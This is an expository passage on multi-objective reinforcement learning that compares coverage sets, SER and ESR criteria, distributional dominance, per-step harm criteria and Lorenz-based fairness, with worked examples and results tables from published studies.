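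The dam and the clinic seem to raise different objections. The problem with the dam policy is the flood, and a flood caused by bad weather under a deterministic policy would be just as bad. Banning randomised policies therefore removes only one source of terrible outcomes. An operator who fears floods needs to judge single runs or limit the probability of a flood. In the clinic, patients may object to the lottery itself, because two people with identical test results would get different drugs and the doctor could give neither of them a medical reason. No utility function of average outcomes can express that complaint, so the designers have to handle it by restricting which policies are allowed.

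If the passenger refuses the coin and travels only once, her options are again A, B, C and D. B is her best journey, and the planner needs the Pareto coverage set.

### Memory as a substitute for chance

A user who refuses the coin but faces the same choice repeatedly can alternate between policies instead. A commuter can take A on Mondays, C on Tuesdays, and so on. If a run is a month of 20 trips, this deterministic policy averages (5.5, 5.5) per trip. It is more reliable than a fair coin, which would give her at least 14 trips with the same policy in about 12% of months.

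The policy needs memory because each day's action depends on the previous day's. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need such policies, since some stationary policy is always optimal. With several objectives, policies with memory can dominate stationary deterministic ones, a result that Hayes et al. and Röpke et al. both credit to White (1982). This is why the taxonomy specifies non-stationary policies in the two cells that combine increasing utility with deterministic policies.

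Steering methods exploit this by switching between deterministic base policies over time. *Reinforcement learning of pareto-optimal multiobjective policies using steering* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2015) presented two such algorithms. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) reported substantial improvements over stationary deterministic policies.

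Memory cannot always replace randomisation, particularly when early rewards count for much more than later ones. If the delivery agent's discount factor is 0.5, it can collect once and then deliver forever, which gives exactly (3, 3). With a discount factor of 0.25, its first reward is worth 3 and all the later ones together are worth 1. A deterministic policy, even with memory, then gets at least 3 on one objective and at most 1 on the other, so the agent can average (2, 2) only by randomising.

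### Finding unsupported policies with IPRO

When deterministic policies leave gaps like this, designers need a method that can find unsupported policies such as B. Röpke and colleagues developed IPRO, short for Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, for this purpose. It relies on a subroutine called a Pareto oracle. Given a minimum for each objective, the oracle returns an undominated policy that exceeds all the minimums, or reports that there is none. (Some oracles guarantee only a weakly Pareto-optimal policy.)

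On the four journeys, the search goes like this:

1. IPRO maximises each objective separately and finds A and C. The best values are 10 and 10 and the worst are 1 and 1, so any other Pareto-optimal journey must lie in the box between (1, 1) and (10, 10).
2. It asks the oracle for a journey that exceeds 1 on both objectives and gets B. It can now discard everything below B, and also everything above B on both objectives, because such a journey would have ruled out B as an answer. Two rectangles remain.
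3. It asks for a journey with speed above 4 and comfort above 1. There is none, so the first rectangle is empty.
4. It asks for speed above 1 and comfort above 4. There is none, and the search ends with A, B and C.

At every stage, IPRO can also bound what it might have missed, using the distance from the upper corners of the unexplored region to the nearest policies already found. The bound is 9 after the first step. It falls to 3 once the search has found B, which means that any undiscovered Pareto-optimal journey is within 3 points of a known one on each objective. After the last step it is 0. Röpke and colleagues prove that, with an exact oracle and a positive tolerance, the search stops after finitely many steps with a front accurate to within the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, it converges to the exact front in the limit.

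IPRO's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its oracle. If policies may be stochastic and the designers know the model, an exact oracle runs in polynomial time. For deterministic policies with memory, where the problem is NP-hard, Röpke and colleagues use learning algorithms as approximate oracles. If IPRO later finds that an oracle's answer was wrong, it replays its steps with the correction, but it can't correct errors it never detects.

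They compared three versions of IPRO with GPI-LS and Envelope, which assume a convex front, and with PCN, which is designed for deterministic environments. Each number below is the largest distance from any Pareto-optimal vector to the nearest vector the method returned, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
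| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

Deep Sea Treasure has many unsupported policies, and the two convex methods do badly there, as the theory predicts. In Minecart, a cart collects two ores while saving fuel. Its front is convex by design, and the convex methods come out slightly ahead. In MO-Reacher, the agent tries to stay close to four balls at once. The front is mostly convex, so IPRO's lead with two of its three oracles probably comes more from how well the methods learn than from unsupported policies. Röpke and colleagues estimated the true front by pooling the results of all the methods, so a policy that every method missed does not count against any of them.

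IPRO also tends to need more training experience than competing methods because it learns one policy at a time. Designers who rule out randomised policies therefore need more computation, but in a task like Minecart their users may gain little over a CCS.

### What "the CCS is enough" depends on

Whether a CCS is enough depends on the users' utility functions, the policies they accept, and whether they judge averages or single runs. If their utility functions are linear, a CCS is enough regardless of the other two factors. It is also enough for all increasing utility functions if users accept mixtures and judge policies by their averages.

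The coin can stop helping when only the criterion changes. Suppose every trip on A gives exactly (10, 1), every trip on B gives (4, 4) and every trip on C gives (1, 10). A passenger who multiplies speed by comfort on each trip and then averages the products scores 10 whichever way the coin lands. She would score 16 with B, so choosing from {A, C} still loses her the same 6 points as before.

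## Utility of the average outcome and average utility of outcomes

The passenger who multiplies speed by comfort prefers the coin toss between A and C to B if she averages each score over her trips and then multiplies the averages, but she prefers B if she multiplies the two scores for each trip and then averages the products.

### Where the average comes in

Under scalarised expected returns (SER) she averages first, and under expected scalarised returns (ESR) she applies her utility function to each run first:

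$$U_{\text{SER}}(\pi) = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}^{\pi}]\big), \qquad U_{\text{ESR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G}^{\pi})\big]$$

The proof that the two agree for linear utility takes one line, and it holds even when the objectives rise and fall together:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}^{\pi}\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i G^{\pi}_i\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[G^{\pi}_i\big] = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{G}^{\pi}\big]$$

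For other users the two criteria can differ in either direction. If every trip on A, B or C gives exactly its value vector, three passengers score the fair coin like this:

| Utility function | Coin under SER | Coin under ESR | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × comfort | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| speed × comfort | 30.25 | 10 | 16 |
| speed² + comfort² | 60.5 | 101 | 32 |

By Jensen's inequality, the utility of the average outcome is at least the average utility of the outcomes when the utility function is concave over the possible outcomes, and at most the average utility when it is convex.

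The right criterion depends on how the user experiences the results. Hayes and colleagues point out that somebody who makes the same journey every day may want a good balance over a long period or on each trip. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* gives the example of a power station with an emissions limit. A yearly limit suggests SER because clean days can offset dirty ones, while a fine for every day above the limit suggests ESR because they can't. ESR also suits one-off decisions, such as a town's choice between a gas plant and batteries for its solar farms.

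People affected by the same policy may need different criteria. A hospital that treats thousands of patients with one protocol sees something close to the average result, but each patient gets a single outcome.

### A coin never helps under ESR

If a mixture policy picks $\pi_k$ with probability $\lambda_k$, its average utility is the weighted average of what its components give:

$$U_{\text{ESR}}(\text{mix}) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, U_{\text{ESR}}(\pi_k) \;\leq\; \max_k\, U_{\text{ESR}}(\pi_k)$$

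So an ESR user always likes some component of a mixture at least as much as the mixture itself. Mixtures therefore make a convex coverage set (CCS) sufficient for all increasing utility functions only under SER. Passengers who judge single trips may need B whether or not they accept a policy chosen by coin flip.

### What the front of averages leaves out

Offering the coin can even leave them worse off. The coin's average outcome dominates B, so an algorithm that computes the Pareto front of all policies, including mixtures, discards B, the journey that the multiplying passenger likes best.

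Chance in the environment can cause the same problem even when randomised policies are banned. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, describe a patient who scores a treatment by its efficacy times its comfort. One treatment gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives (0.45, 0.45). The averages are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.45), so the first treatment dominates. But the first treatment always gives the patient a utility of 0, while the second gives her 0.2025. If the doctor shows her only the Pareto front of average outcomes, she will not see the second treatment.

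Users who enjoy a gamble can lose out too. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* compares two lotteries. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. Their averages are (3, 3) and (1.9, 2.9), so again the first dominates. A user who adds the squares of the two scores prefers the first lottery under SER, by 18 to 12.02, but the second under ESR, by 19.4 to 19, because of its small chance of a 10.

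### Comparing whole distributions

To avoid discarding such policies, an algorithm has to compare everything that could happen under one policy with everything that could happen under another. With a single objective, economists have a standard way to do this. A random return $X$ first-order stochastically dominates $Y$ if it is at least as likely to exceed every threshold:

$$P(X > z) \geq P(Y > z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

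Every user with an increasing utility function then gets at least as much expected utility from $X$ as from $Y$, so designers can discard $Y$ without knowing the user's utility function.

With several objectives, a "threshold" can mean more than one thing. The standard definition uses upper sets. An upper set is a set of vectors that contains, along with any vector, everything at least as good on every objective. "Speed and comfort both at least 4" is an upper set, and so is "speed or comfort at least 4". $\mathbf{X}$ dominates $\mathbf{Y}$ in this sense if

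$$P(\mathbf{X} \in M) \geq P(\mathbf{Y} \in M) \quad \text{for every upper set } M$$

This condition protects every increasing utility function. To see why, take a non-negative $u$ and write its average as

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{X})] = \int_0^{\infty} P\big(u(\mathbf{X}) > c\big)\, dc$$

For an increasing $u$, the vectors with utility above $c$ form an upper set, so each probability in the integral is at least as large for $\mathbf{X}$ as for $\mathbf{Y}$. The condition is also necessary, because if some upper set $M$ is more likely under $\mathbf{Y}$, a user whose utility is 1 inside $M$ and 0 outside it prefers $\mathbf{Y}$.

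A simpler method compares joint cumulative distribution functions. $F_{\mathbf{X}}(\mathbf{v})$ is the probability that $\mathbf{X}$ is at most $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective, and the method requires

$$F_{\mathbf{X}}(\mathbf{v}) \leq F_{\mathbf{Y}}(\mathbf{v}) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{v}$$

The two definitions coincide for one objective, but the joint comparison is weaker for two or more. It uses only $1 - F_{\mathbf{X}}(\mathbf{v})$, the probability that at least one objective exceeds its threshold, and not the probability that all of them do.

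### Röpke's correction

Röpke and colleagues built their 2023 theory on the joint comparison. In a "critical note" in his 2026 dissertation, Röpke writes that he learned only after that work that the standard definition for vectors is stronger. He also gives an example in which the joint comparison misleads:

- $\mathbf{X}$ is (2, 4) with probability 2/3 and (4, 2) with probability 1/3.
- $\mathbf{Y}$ is (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4), each with probability 1/3.

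The two cumulative distributions differ only where the thresholds on both objectives are at least 2 and below 4. In that region $F_{\mathbf{X}}$ is 0 and $F_{\mathbf{Y}}$ is 1/3, because only $\mathbf{Y}$ can give (2, 2), so $\mathbf{X}$ dominates $\mathbf{Y}$ in the joint comparison. But only $\mathbf{Y}$ can give (4, 4). The passenger who multiplies the two objectives gets a utility of 8 from every outcome of $\mathbf{X}$, and 4, 8 or 16 from $\mathbf{Y}$, which averages 9.33. She therefore prefers $\mathbf{Y}$, the policy that designers would discard if they followed the joint comparison.

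Röpke uses a smoothed version of the product that also increases for negative numbers, and gets 8.55 for $\mathbf{X}$ and 9.74 for $\mathbf{Y}$. Under the standard definition, neither policy dominates the other. The probability that at least one score reaches 4 is 1 for $\mathbf{X}$ and 2/3 for $\mathbf{Y}$, but the probability that both do is 0 for $\mathbf{X}$ and 1/3 for $\mathbf{Y}$.

He keeps the joint comparison anyway because it is much easier to compute than a check of every upper set and because it removes more policies, which leaves users with shorter lists. It also appears to be sufficient for users he calls multivariate risk-averse, a term from a 1975 paper by the economist Scott Richard.

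### Who the joint comparison protects

A user with two objectives is multivariate risk-averse if her utility function is increasing and its cross-derivative is never positive:

$$u_{12} = \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial v_1\, \partial v_2} \leq 0$$

In words, an extra point on one objective is worth no more to her when she already has a lot of the other. Integration by parts, the method used in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, explains why this condition matters. Suppose the returns are bounded, with $m_1$ and $m_2$ the highest possible values, and write $\Delta F$ for $F_{\mathbf{X}} - F_{\mathbf{Y}}$ and $\Delta F_1$, $\Delta F_2$ for the same difference on each objective alone. Then

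$$\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{X})] - \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{Y})] = -\!\int\! u_1(s, m_2)\, \Delta F_1(s)\, ds \;-\! \int\! u_2(m_1, t)\, \Delta F_2(t)\, dt \;+\! \iint\! u_{12}(s, t)\, \Delta F(s, t)\, ds\, dt$$

If $\mathbf{X}$ dominates in the joint comparison, no $\Delta F$ term is ever positive. The first two integrals then count in favour of $\mathbf{X}$ for any increasing $u$, but the double integral does so only if $u_{12}$ is zero or negative. For the passenger who multiplies the two objectives, $u_{12} = 1$, so the double integral counts against $\mathbf{X}$. In Röpke's example, each objective on its own has the same distribution under both policies, so the first two integrals vanish. The integrand of the double integral is −1/3 over a square of area 4, which gives −1.33, the difference between 8 and 9.33.

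Röpke lists as an open question whether the joint comparison alone guarantees these users at least equal expected utility. The identity above implies that it does when returns are bounded and the utility function is twice differentiable.

The name "risk-averse" is misleading, since the condition restricts only how the objectives interact. If a passenger's utility is the sum of the squares of speed and comfort, its cross-derivative is 0, so she belongs to the class even though she would gamble on either objective. László Dávid, the Hungarian water official, fits the name better, since he turned down the gamble on two attributes that a passenger who multiplies speed and comfort would take. That second passenger is outside the class, even though she cares more than most about balance within a trip.

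### Four sets for users who judge single outcomes

Researchers have proposed four sets of policies based on such comparisons. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* introduced the ESR set, which contains the policies that no other policy ESR-dominates. One policy ESR-dominates another if it is at least as likely to produce a return vector that Pareto-dominates any given vector, and more likely for at least one. The paper also presents comparing cumulative distributions as a valid test, but with two objectives the two tests can give different results. In Röpke's example, neither policy dominates by the first test, since $\mathbf{X}$ is more likely to Pareto-dominate (2, 2) and $\mathbf{Y}$ is more likely to Pareto-dominate (3, 3), but $\mathbf{X}$ dominates by the second.

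The paper claims that the ESR set covers all increasing utility functions. Its proof applies only to two objectives, non-negative returns and utility functions with $u_{12} \leq 0$. Röpke adds that the argument implicitly assumes that the objectives are independent. If they were independent under every policy, the broader claim would hold, because dominance on each objective separately would then imply dominance in the standard sense. He notes that objectives usually conflict in practice.

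The distributional undominated set (DUS) of Röpke and colleagues uses a slightly stricter condition, distributional dominance. A policy must dominate in the joint comparison and also be strictly better on at least one objective taken alone. In Röpke's example, a user who adds the two scores gets 6 from both policies, so both can be best for her. The extra requirement ensures that the DUS keeps both. For two objectives, Röpke proves that a distributionally dominant policy gives every multivariate risk-averse user strictly more expected utility, so the DUS contains all their best policies.

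The DUS can still fail other users. Suppose we raise every speed in $\mathbf{X}$ by 0.1, which gives (2.1, 4) and (4.1, 2). $\mathbf{X}$ now distributionally dominates $\mathbf{Y}$, so $\mathbf{Y}$ leaves the DUS. The passenger who multiplies gets 8.33 from the new $\mathbf{X}$ but still prefers $\mathbf{Y}$, which gives 9.33.

Distributional dominance also implies Pareto dominance of the averages, so the DUS contains every policy on the Pareto front. It therefore includes an optimal policy for SER users with any increasing utility function. Designers who don't know which criterion applies can learn this large set first and prune it later.

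The convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) is smaller because it leaves out every policy that some mixture of the others distributionally dominates. Users don't have to accept randomised policies, because if a mixture gives a user more expected utility than a policy $\pi$, at least one of its components does too, and she can choose that component. A linear programme finds the best mixture to test against each policy, much like the earlier test for the CCS. The CDUS contains the best policies for the same multivariate risk-averse users as the DUS, but unlike the DUS, it can leave out the best policies for some SER users.

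Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023), started from the users instead. In their definition, one policy dominates another if their return distributions differ and every user with a weakly increasing utility function gets at least as much expected utility from the first. This is the standard upper-set order. A policy is distributionally Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. They prove that any policy that is best for a strictly increasing utility function is distributionally Pareto-optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal policy is too. This gives the widest guarantee of the four:

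| Set | Users with a guaranteed best policy under ESR | Under SER |
|---|---|---|
| ESR set | multivariate risk-averse, two objectives | not its purpose |
| DUS | multivariate risk-averse, two objectives | all increasing |
| CDUS | multivariate risk-averse, two objectives | linear |
| Distributionally Pareto-optimal policies | all strictly increasing | all increasing |

For more than two objectives, Röpke and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Marco Scarsini that extends the link between the joint comparison and expected utility, but the dissertation lists extending its own theorems as an open problem.

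A wide guarantee does not make a set easy to compute. Cai and colleagues do not search for all distributionally Pareto-optimal policies. Their program generates 20 varied increasing utility functions with neural networks and trains one policy for each. To use ordinary learning algorithms, it gives the agent a record $\mathbf{z}_t$ of the return collected so far and replaces the reward vector with the change in utility, $\gamma^{-t}\,[u(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}) - u(\mathbf{z}_t)]$. Discounting cancels the factor $\gamma^{-t}$, and the changes add up to the utility of the whole run minus a constant:

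$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, \gamma^{-t}\big[u(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}) - u(\mathbf{z}_t)\big] = u(\mathbf{z}_{T+1}) - u(\mathbf{z}_0)$$

An agent that maximises the expected sum of these rewards therefore maximises ESR utility. If training succeeds, each of the 20 policies belongs in the set, but 20 may not be enough for users with other utility functions.

Cai and colleagues compared their method with four others on five benchmark tasks, with 20 policies for each method. They generated 100 random constraints on the returns and recorded how likely each method's best policy was to satisfy each constraint. Their method came first or tied for first on all five tasks. In one task, in which a simulated robot hops, its average probability was 0.76 and the best rival's was 0.47. On a second measure, which rewards high averages and low variation, their method led on three tasks.

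### How the sets fit together

The convex hull, meaning all policies that are best for some linear user, lies inside the Pareto front and inside the CDUS, and both of those lie inside the DUS. In the diagram, an arrow points from each set to one that contains it:

$$\begin{array}{ccccc}
 & & \text{Pareto front} & & \\
 & \nearrow & & \searrow & \\
\text{convex hull} & & & & \text{DUS} \\
 & \searrow & & \nearrow & \\
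 & & \text{CDUS} & &
\end{array}$$

In general, neither the Pareto front nor the CDUS contains the other. Röpke proves this with four policies:

- $\pi_1$ always gives (5, 1).
- $\pi_2$ always gives (1, 5).
- $\pi_3$ gives (3, 1) or (1, 3) with equal probability, an average of (2, 2).
- $\pi_4$ gives (1, 10) with probability 0.49 and (1, 0) otherwise, an average of (1, 4.9).

None of the other averages dominates (2, 2), so $\pi_3$ is on the Pareto front. But an even mixture of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ gives (5, 1) or (1, 5), which is better than $\pi_3$ in both cases, so $\pi_3$ is not in the CDUS. The average of $\pi_2$ dominates that of $\pi_4$, so $\pi_4$ is not on the front. It is in the CDUS because no mixture of the other policies can score 10 on the second objective. Under ESR, a user whose utility is the sum of the squared scores gets 50 from $\pi_4$ and 26 from $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$, so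 the Pareto front omits a policy she prefers to both.

The policy $\pi_3$ also shows that the set of distributionally Pareto-optimal policies can be larger than users need. It belongs to the set because neither $\pi_1$ nor $\pi_2$ alone dominates it, but every user with a strictly increasing utility function prefers at least one of them to $\pi_3$.

### How much longer the lists become

Röpke and colleagues measured the sizes of these sets on randomly generated two-objective problems in which each action led to one or two possible next states. They used three problem sizes, with five random seeds for each. Their algorithm, DIMOQ, stores a set of possible return distributions for each action in each state and removes the distributionally dominated ones. It estimated the transition probabilities from 50,000 random walks, then trained for 2,000 episodes. The percentages below are the average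 share of the DUS that also belongs to each smaller set.

| Problem | States, actions, steps | Mean size of DUS | Also in CDUS | Also on Pareto front | Also in convex hull | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5, 2, 3 | 13.0 | 95.71% | 39.88% | 36.07% | 1 min |
| Medium | 10, 3, 5 | 372.2 | 61.27% | 6.28% | 2.87% | 1 h 49 min |
| Large | 15, 4, 7 | 639.0 | 53.00% | 3.43% | 1.33% | 17 h |

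On the large problems, the Pareto front has roughly 20 policies and the CDUS has more than 300. A person could read through 20 policies but hardly 300. Most of the extra policies have dominated average outcomes, so a method that compares only averages would discard them. The CDUS contained the whole Pareto front in every run, although the theory does not guarantee this.

The size of the DUS varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.73 on the small problems and 221.71 on the large ones. The reported sets are also approximations, because DIMOQ kept the computation manageable by grouping similar distributions whenever a set grew past a limit of 10, 15 or 20 and keeping one random member of each group. The researchers acknowledge that random problems lack the structure of real ones.

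In his dissertation, Röpke follows this experiment with a decision-support case on one of the random problems. One user's utility is the product of the two objectives and the other's is the smaller of the two, both under ESR. The best policies on the Pareto front give them expected utilities of 34.87 and 5.37. In the DUS, both users prefer the same policy, whose average outcome is Pareto-dominated. It gives them 49.59 and 6.49, improvements of 42% and 21%.

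Both users value one objective more when they have more of the other, so neither is multivariate risk-averse, and Röpke's theorem does not guarantee their gains. The DUS contained a much better policy for them than the Pareto front did, but it may have left out an even better one. To guarantee that the list includes each user's best policy, the designers would need the standard upper-set order, which would take more computation and produce a longer list.

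### Harm per day, per month and on average

SER and ESR are not the only options. A user can also apply her utility function to the reward at every step and add up the results. Mertens and colleagues call this criterion returns of scalarised rewards (RSR):

$$U_{\text{RSR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, u(\mathbf{r}_{k+1})\Big]$$

Applying the utility function to the reward at each time step, then summing the results, suits harms that happen in a single moment. In a car, the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, so many light bumps are less dangerous than one crash with the same total force. With a linear utility function, the best policy under this criterion is also the best under the utility of the average return and the average utility of returns.

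Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can involve non-linear effects on all three timescales, and that existing methods handle only one at a time. In their example, three employees of a company share three tasks that expose them to toxic substances. A large dose can do harm within a day, smaller doses can add up to harm within a month, and low exposure can do harm over years. They match these effects to RSR, ESR and SER, respectively.

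Every day for 30 days, each employee does one task. More skilled employees receive a smaller share of the task's toxicity. Before random variation, the daily doses are:

| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

For each employee, utility follows an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the dose passes a threshold. The daily threshold is 25 and the monthly one is 400. The company's utility is the sum over the three employees. Mertens and colleagues trained a different algorithm for each criterion, plus an evolutionary method that multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run utilities together. The learned schedules differed:

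- Under RSR, employees mostly stayed on the tasks that matched their skill.
- Under ESR, they switched tasks so that everybody's monthly total stayed near 400, with some days above the daily limit.
- Under SER, employees 1 and 2 rotated and stayed below the monthly threshold, while employee 3 took much more than her share.
- With the combined utility, employee 3 did the most toxic task even more often.

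They conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection. Arithmetic supports this. An employee's dose divided by one minus her skill equals the toxicity of her task, and the toxicities of the three tasks always add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. If all three employees received equal monthly doses, each would get about 406, so no schedule can keep everybody's average monthly dose below 400. The schedule that matches tasks to skills respects the daily limit on average but gives employee 1 a monthly dose of about 525.

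The experiment is weaker evidence that the best schedule differs between SER and ESR here. If every employee receives a monthly dose of 406, the monthly utility is about 1.4. If employee 3 always does task 1 and employee 2 always does task 3, the monthly doses are about 188, 120 and 1,680, and the utility is about 1.98. Random variation changes these figures only slightly, so sacrificing employee 3 is better than balancing the doses under both ESR and SER. The balanced schedule is therefore not optimal for the chosen utility function, and the difference between the two results probably comes at least partly from the algorithms. Each experiment also used only three random seeds. Sacrificing employee 3 gives a higher utility because the employees' utilities are added together, so the safety of two people can make up for harm to the third.

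The general argument does not depend on this experiment. In radiotherapy, for example, the total dose must be high enough to kill a tumour while each session spares the surrounding organs. A company may likewise care about both its average delivery time and the few customers who wait so long that they write angry reviews.

The daily timescale causes the most trouble for coverage sets. Mertens and colleagues write that the DUS in theory contains all optimal policies under both SER and ESR. Under ESR this holds only for the users described above, and Röpke's theorem does not apply to the toxicity example, which has three objectives. Even a set containing an optimal policy for every SER and ESR user could lack one for somebody who cares about daily peaks, because policies are compared only by their totals for whole runs. Suppose one schedule gives an employee a dose of 35 on ten days and nothing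 on the others, and a second gives her 12 every day. The monthly totals are 350 and 360. If everything else is equal, the first schedule dominates and all four sets leave out the second, although only the second stays within the daily limit of 25.

Designers can stop the first schedule from dominating the second by adding daily harm as a separate objective, on which the second scores better. Mertens and colleagues note that a per-step utility can enter a problem as one more quantity that accumulates over time. But the designers have to know the dose-response curve before training. If users disagree about how harmful a daily dose of 35 is, one extra objective may not be enough.

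## Fairness and other classes between linear and increasing

In the toxicity example, the company's total utility was higher when it sacrificed employee 3 than when it shared the doses equally. Designers who find this unacceptable can rule out such preferences before training. Doing so assumes more than "higher is better" but does not fix an exchange rate between the objectives.

Fairness assumptions make most sense when the objectives stand for people or groups. Suppose the four value vectors now give the benefits of four bus timetables to a northern and a southern district. A = (10, 1) favours the north, C = (1, 10) favours the south, and B = (4, 4) and D = (3, 3) benefit both equally.

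### Lorenz dominance

A planner might accept two principles, impartiality and the transfer principle. Under impartiality, (10, 1) and (1, 10) are equally good because it doesn't matter which district gets which benefit. Under the transfer principle, moving some benefit from a better-off district to a worse-off one is an improvement if the amount is smaller than the gap between them. In an example from *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013), a transfer of 4 turns (14, 6) into (10, 10).

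Together with "more is better", these principles rank some vectors that Pareto dominance cannot. For example, (11, 11) beats (12, 9), because a transfer of 1 turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), and (11, 11) dominates that.

The Lorenz vector makes it unnecessary to search for such chains. To compute it, sort the values from lowest to highest and take running sums:

$$L(\mathbf{v}) = \big(v_{(1)},\; v_{(1)} + v_{(2)},\; \dots,\; v_{(1)} + \dots + v_{(d)}\big), \qquad v_{(1)} \leq v_{(2)} \leq \dots \leq v_{(d)}$$

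The first entry of a Lorenz vector is the benefit to the worst-off group, and the last is the total benefit. One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. Perny and colleagues cite an older theorem that this happens exactly when a sequence of transfers and Pareto improvements can turn the worse vector into the better one.

| Timetable | Benefits (north, south) | Lorenz vector |
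|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | (1, 11) |
| B | (4, 4) | (4, 8) |
| C | (1, 10) | (1, 11) |
| D | (3, 3) | (3, 6) |

B dominates D, as before. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A has the larger total and B gives the worse-off district more. A and C have the same Lorenz vector, so a coverage set needs B and either A or C.

This set is sufficient for every planner whose utility is impartial and rises with each transfer and each Pareto improvement. Such a utility depends only on the Lorenz vector and increases with it, so the earlier arguments about the Pareto coverage set (PCS) also apply to Lorenz vectors. These planners never need a Lorenz-dominated policy, and in a finite collection every undominated Lorenz vector is the best choice for at least one of them.

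A planner who multiplies the two benefits belongs to the class, but one who adds their squares does not, because she prefers inequality. Most planners with linear utilities don't belong either, since unequal weights favour one district. The class is a subset of the increasing functions but does not contain all the linear ones.

A policy can be Lorenz-optimal and still very unequal, as policy A is. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) note the same problem in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, where (8, 0) stays in the Lorenz-optimal set alongside (3, 4) because its total is larger.

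### How much smaller the set gets

Perny and colleagues describe a task much like the delivery agent's, in which any gain on one objective is an equal loss on the other. With 20 decisions, the task has 1,048,576 Pareto-optimal value vectors but only two Lorenz-optimal ones, (524,287, 524,288) and (524,288, 524,287). A coverage set needs only one of these two.

In a second task, each extra point for the worse-off group takes two points from the other group. Every policy that does more for the worse-off group then has a lower total, so none Lorenz-dominates another. With 30 decisions, more than 500 million value vectors remain undominated. But if each entry of the Lorenz vector may fall short by a factor of up to 1.1, two policies are enough, compared with eight for the Pareto front at the same tolerance.

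The assumption saves the most computation when designers build it into the search. In Perny and colleagues' tests on random problems with 50 states, five actions and three objectives, approximating the Pareto front and then filtering it took 169.4 seconds on average, while searching directly for the Lorenz-optimal policies took 4.8 seconds.

### Generalised Gini functions

A planner may want a formula with adjustable weights. The generalised Gini function sorts the benefits and gives the most weight to the worst-off group:

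$$\phi_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, v_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_d > 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

With two districts, let $w$ be the weight on the worse-off one. A and C both score $w + 10(1 - w) = 10 - 9w$, and B scores 4, so B wins when $w$ exceeds two thirds. The planner comes closer to caring only about the total as $w$ approaches one half, and only about the worse-off district as $w$ approaches 1.

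The function is also a weighted sum of the entries of the Lorenz vector, with positive weights $w_1 - w_2$, $w_2 - w_3$ and so on. Gini functions can therefore miss Lorenz-optimal policies, just as linear functions can miss Pareto-optimal ones. Suppose a fifth timetable gives (7, 2), with the Lorenz vector (2, 9). None of the other four Lorenz-dominates it, but it scores $7 - 5w$, and A or B always scores higher. A planner who insists on at least 2 for each district and then maximises the total would choose the fifth timetable.

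If designers expect a Gini function but don't know the weights, they can list several candidates. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, by Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, gives this as one use for its algorithm, which trains a policy for each function on a finite list. Timetable A (or C) is best when the weight on the worse-off district is 0.55 or 0.65, and B is best when it is 0.75, so two policies cover a list of these three functions.

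They apply each function to single runs, so a coin toss between A and C can't replace B. The distributional sets don't guarantee such a planner her best policy either, because she values a gain for one district more when the other is doing well and so is not multivariate risk-averse.

### What fairness assumes about the numbers

Unlike Pareto dominance, Lorenz dominance depends on each objective's units. Suppose the planner records the south's benefits on a scale with twice as many points. A becomes (10, 2) and B becomes (4, 8), with Lorenz vectors (2, 12) and (4, 12). B now dominates A, so A leaves the set even though neither timetable has changed. Designers therefore have to decide that a point represents the same benefit for every group before they use Lorenz dominance.

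Assuming impartiality also excludes some users. If the designers keep only A and B, the best utility available to a planner with weights of 0.3 for the north and 0.7 for the south falls from 7.3 to 4.0. She may have a good reason for her weights, such as decades of poor service in the south. Keeping both A and C protects her here, but not always. For example, (4, 2) Lorenz-dominates (1, 3), although the south is better off under (1, 3).

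### Does the convex coverage set contain the fair policies?

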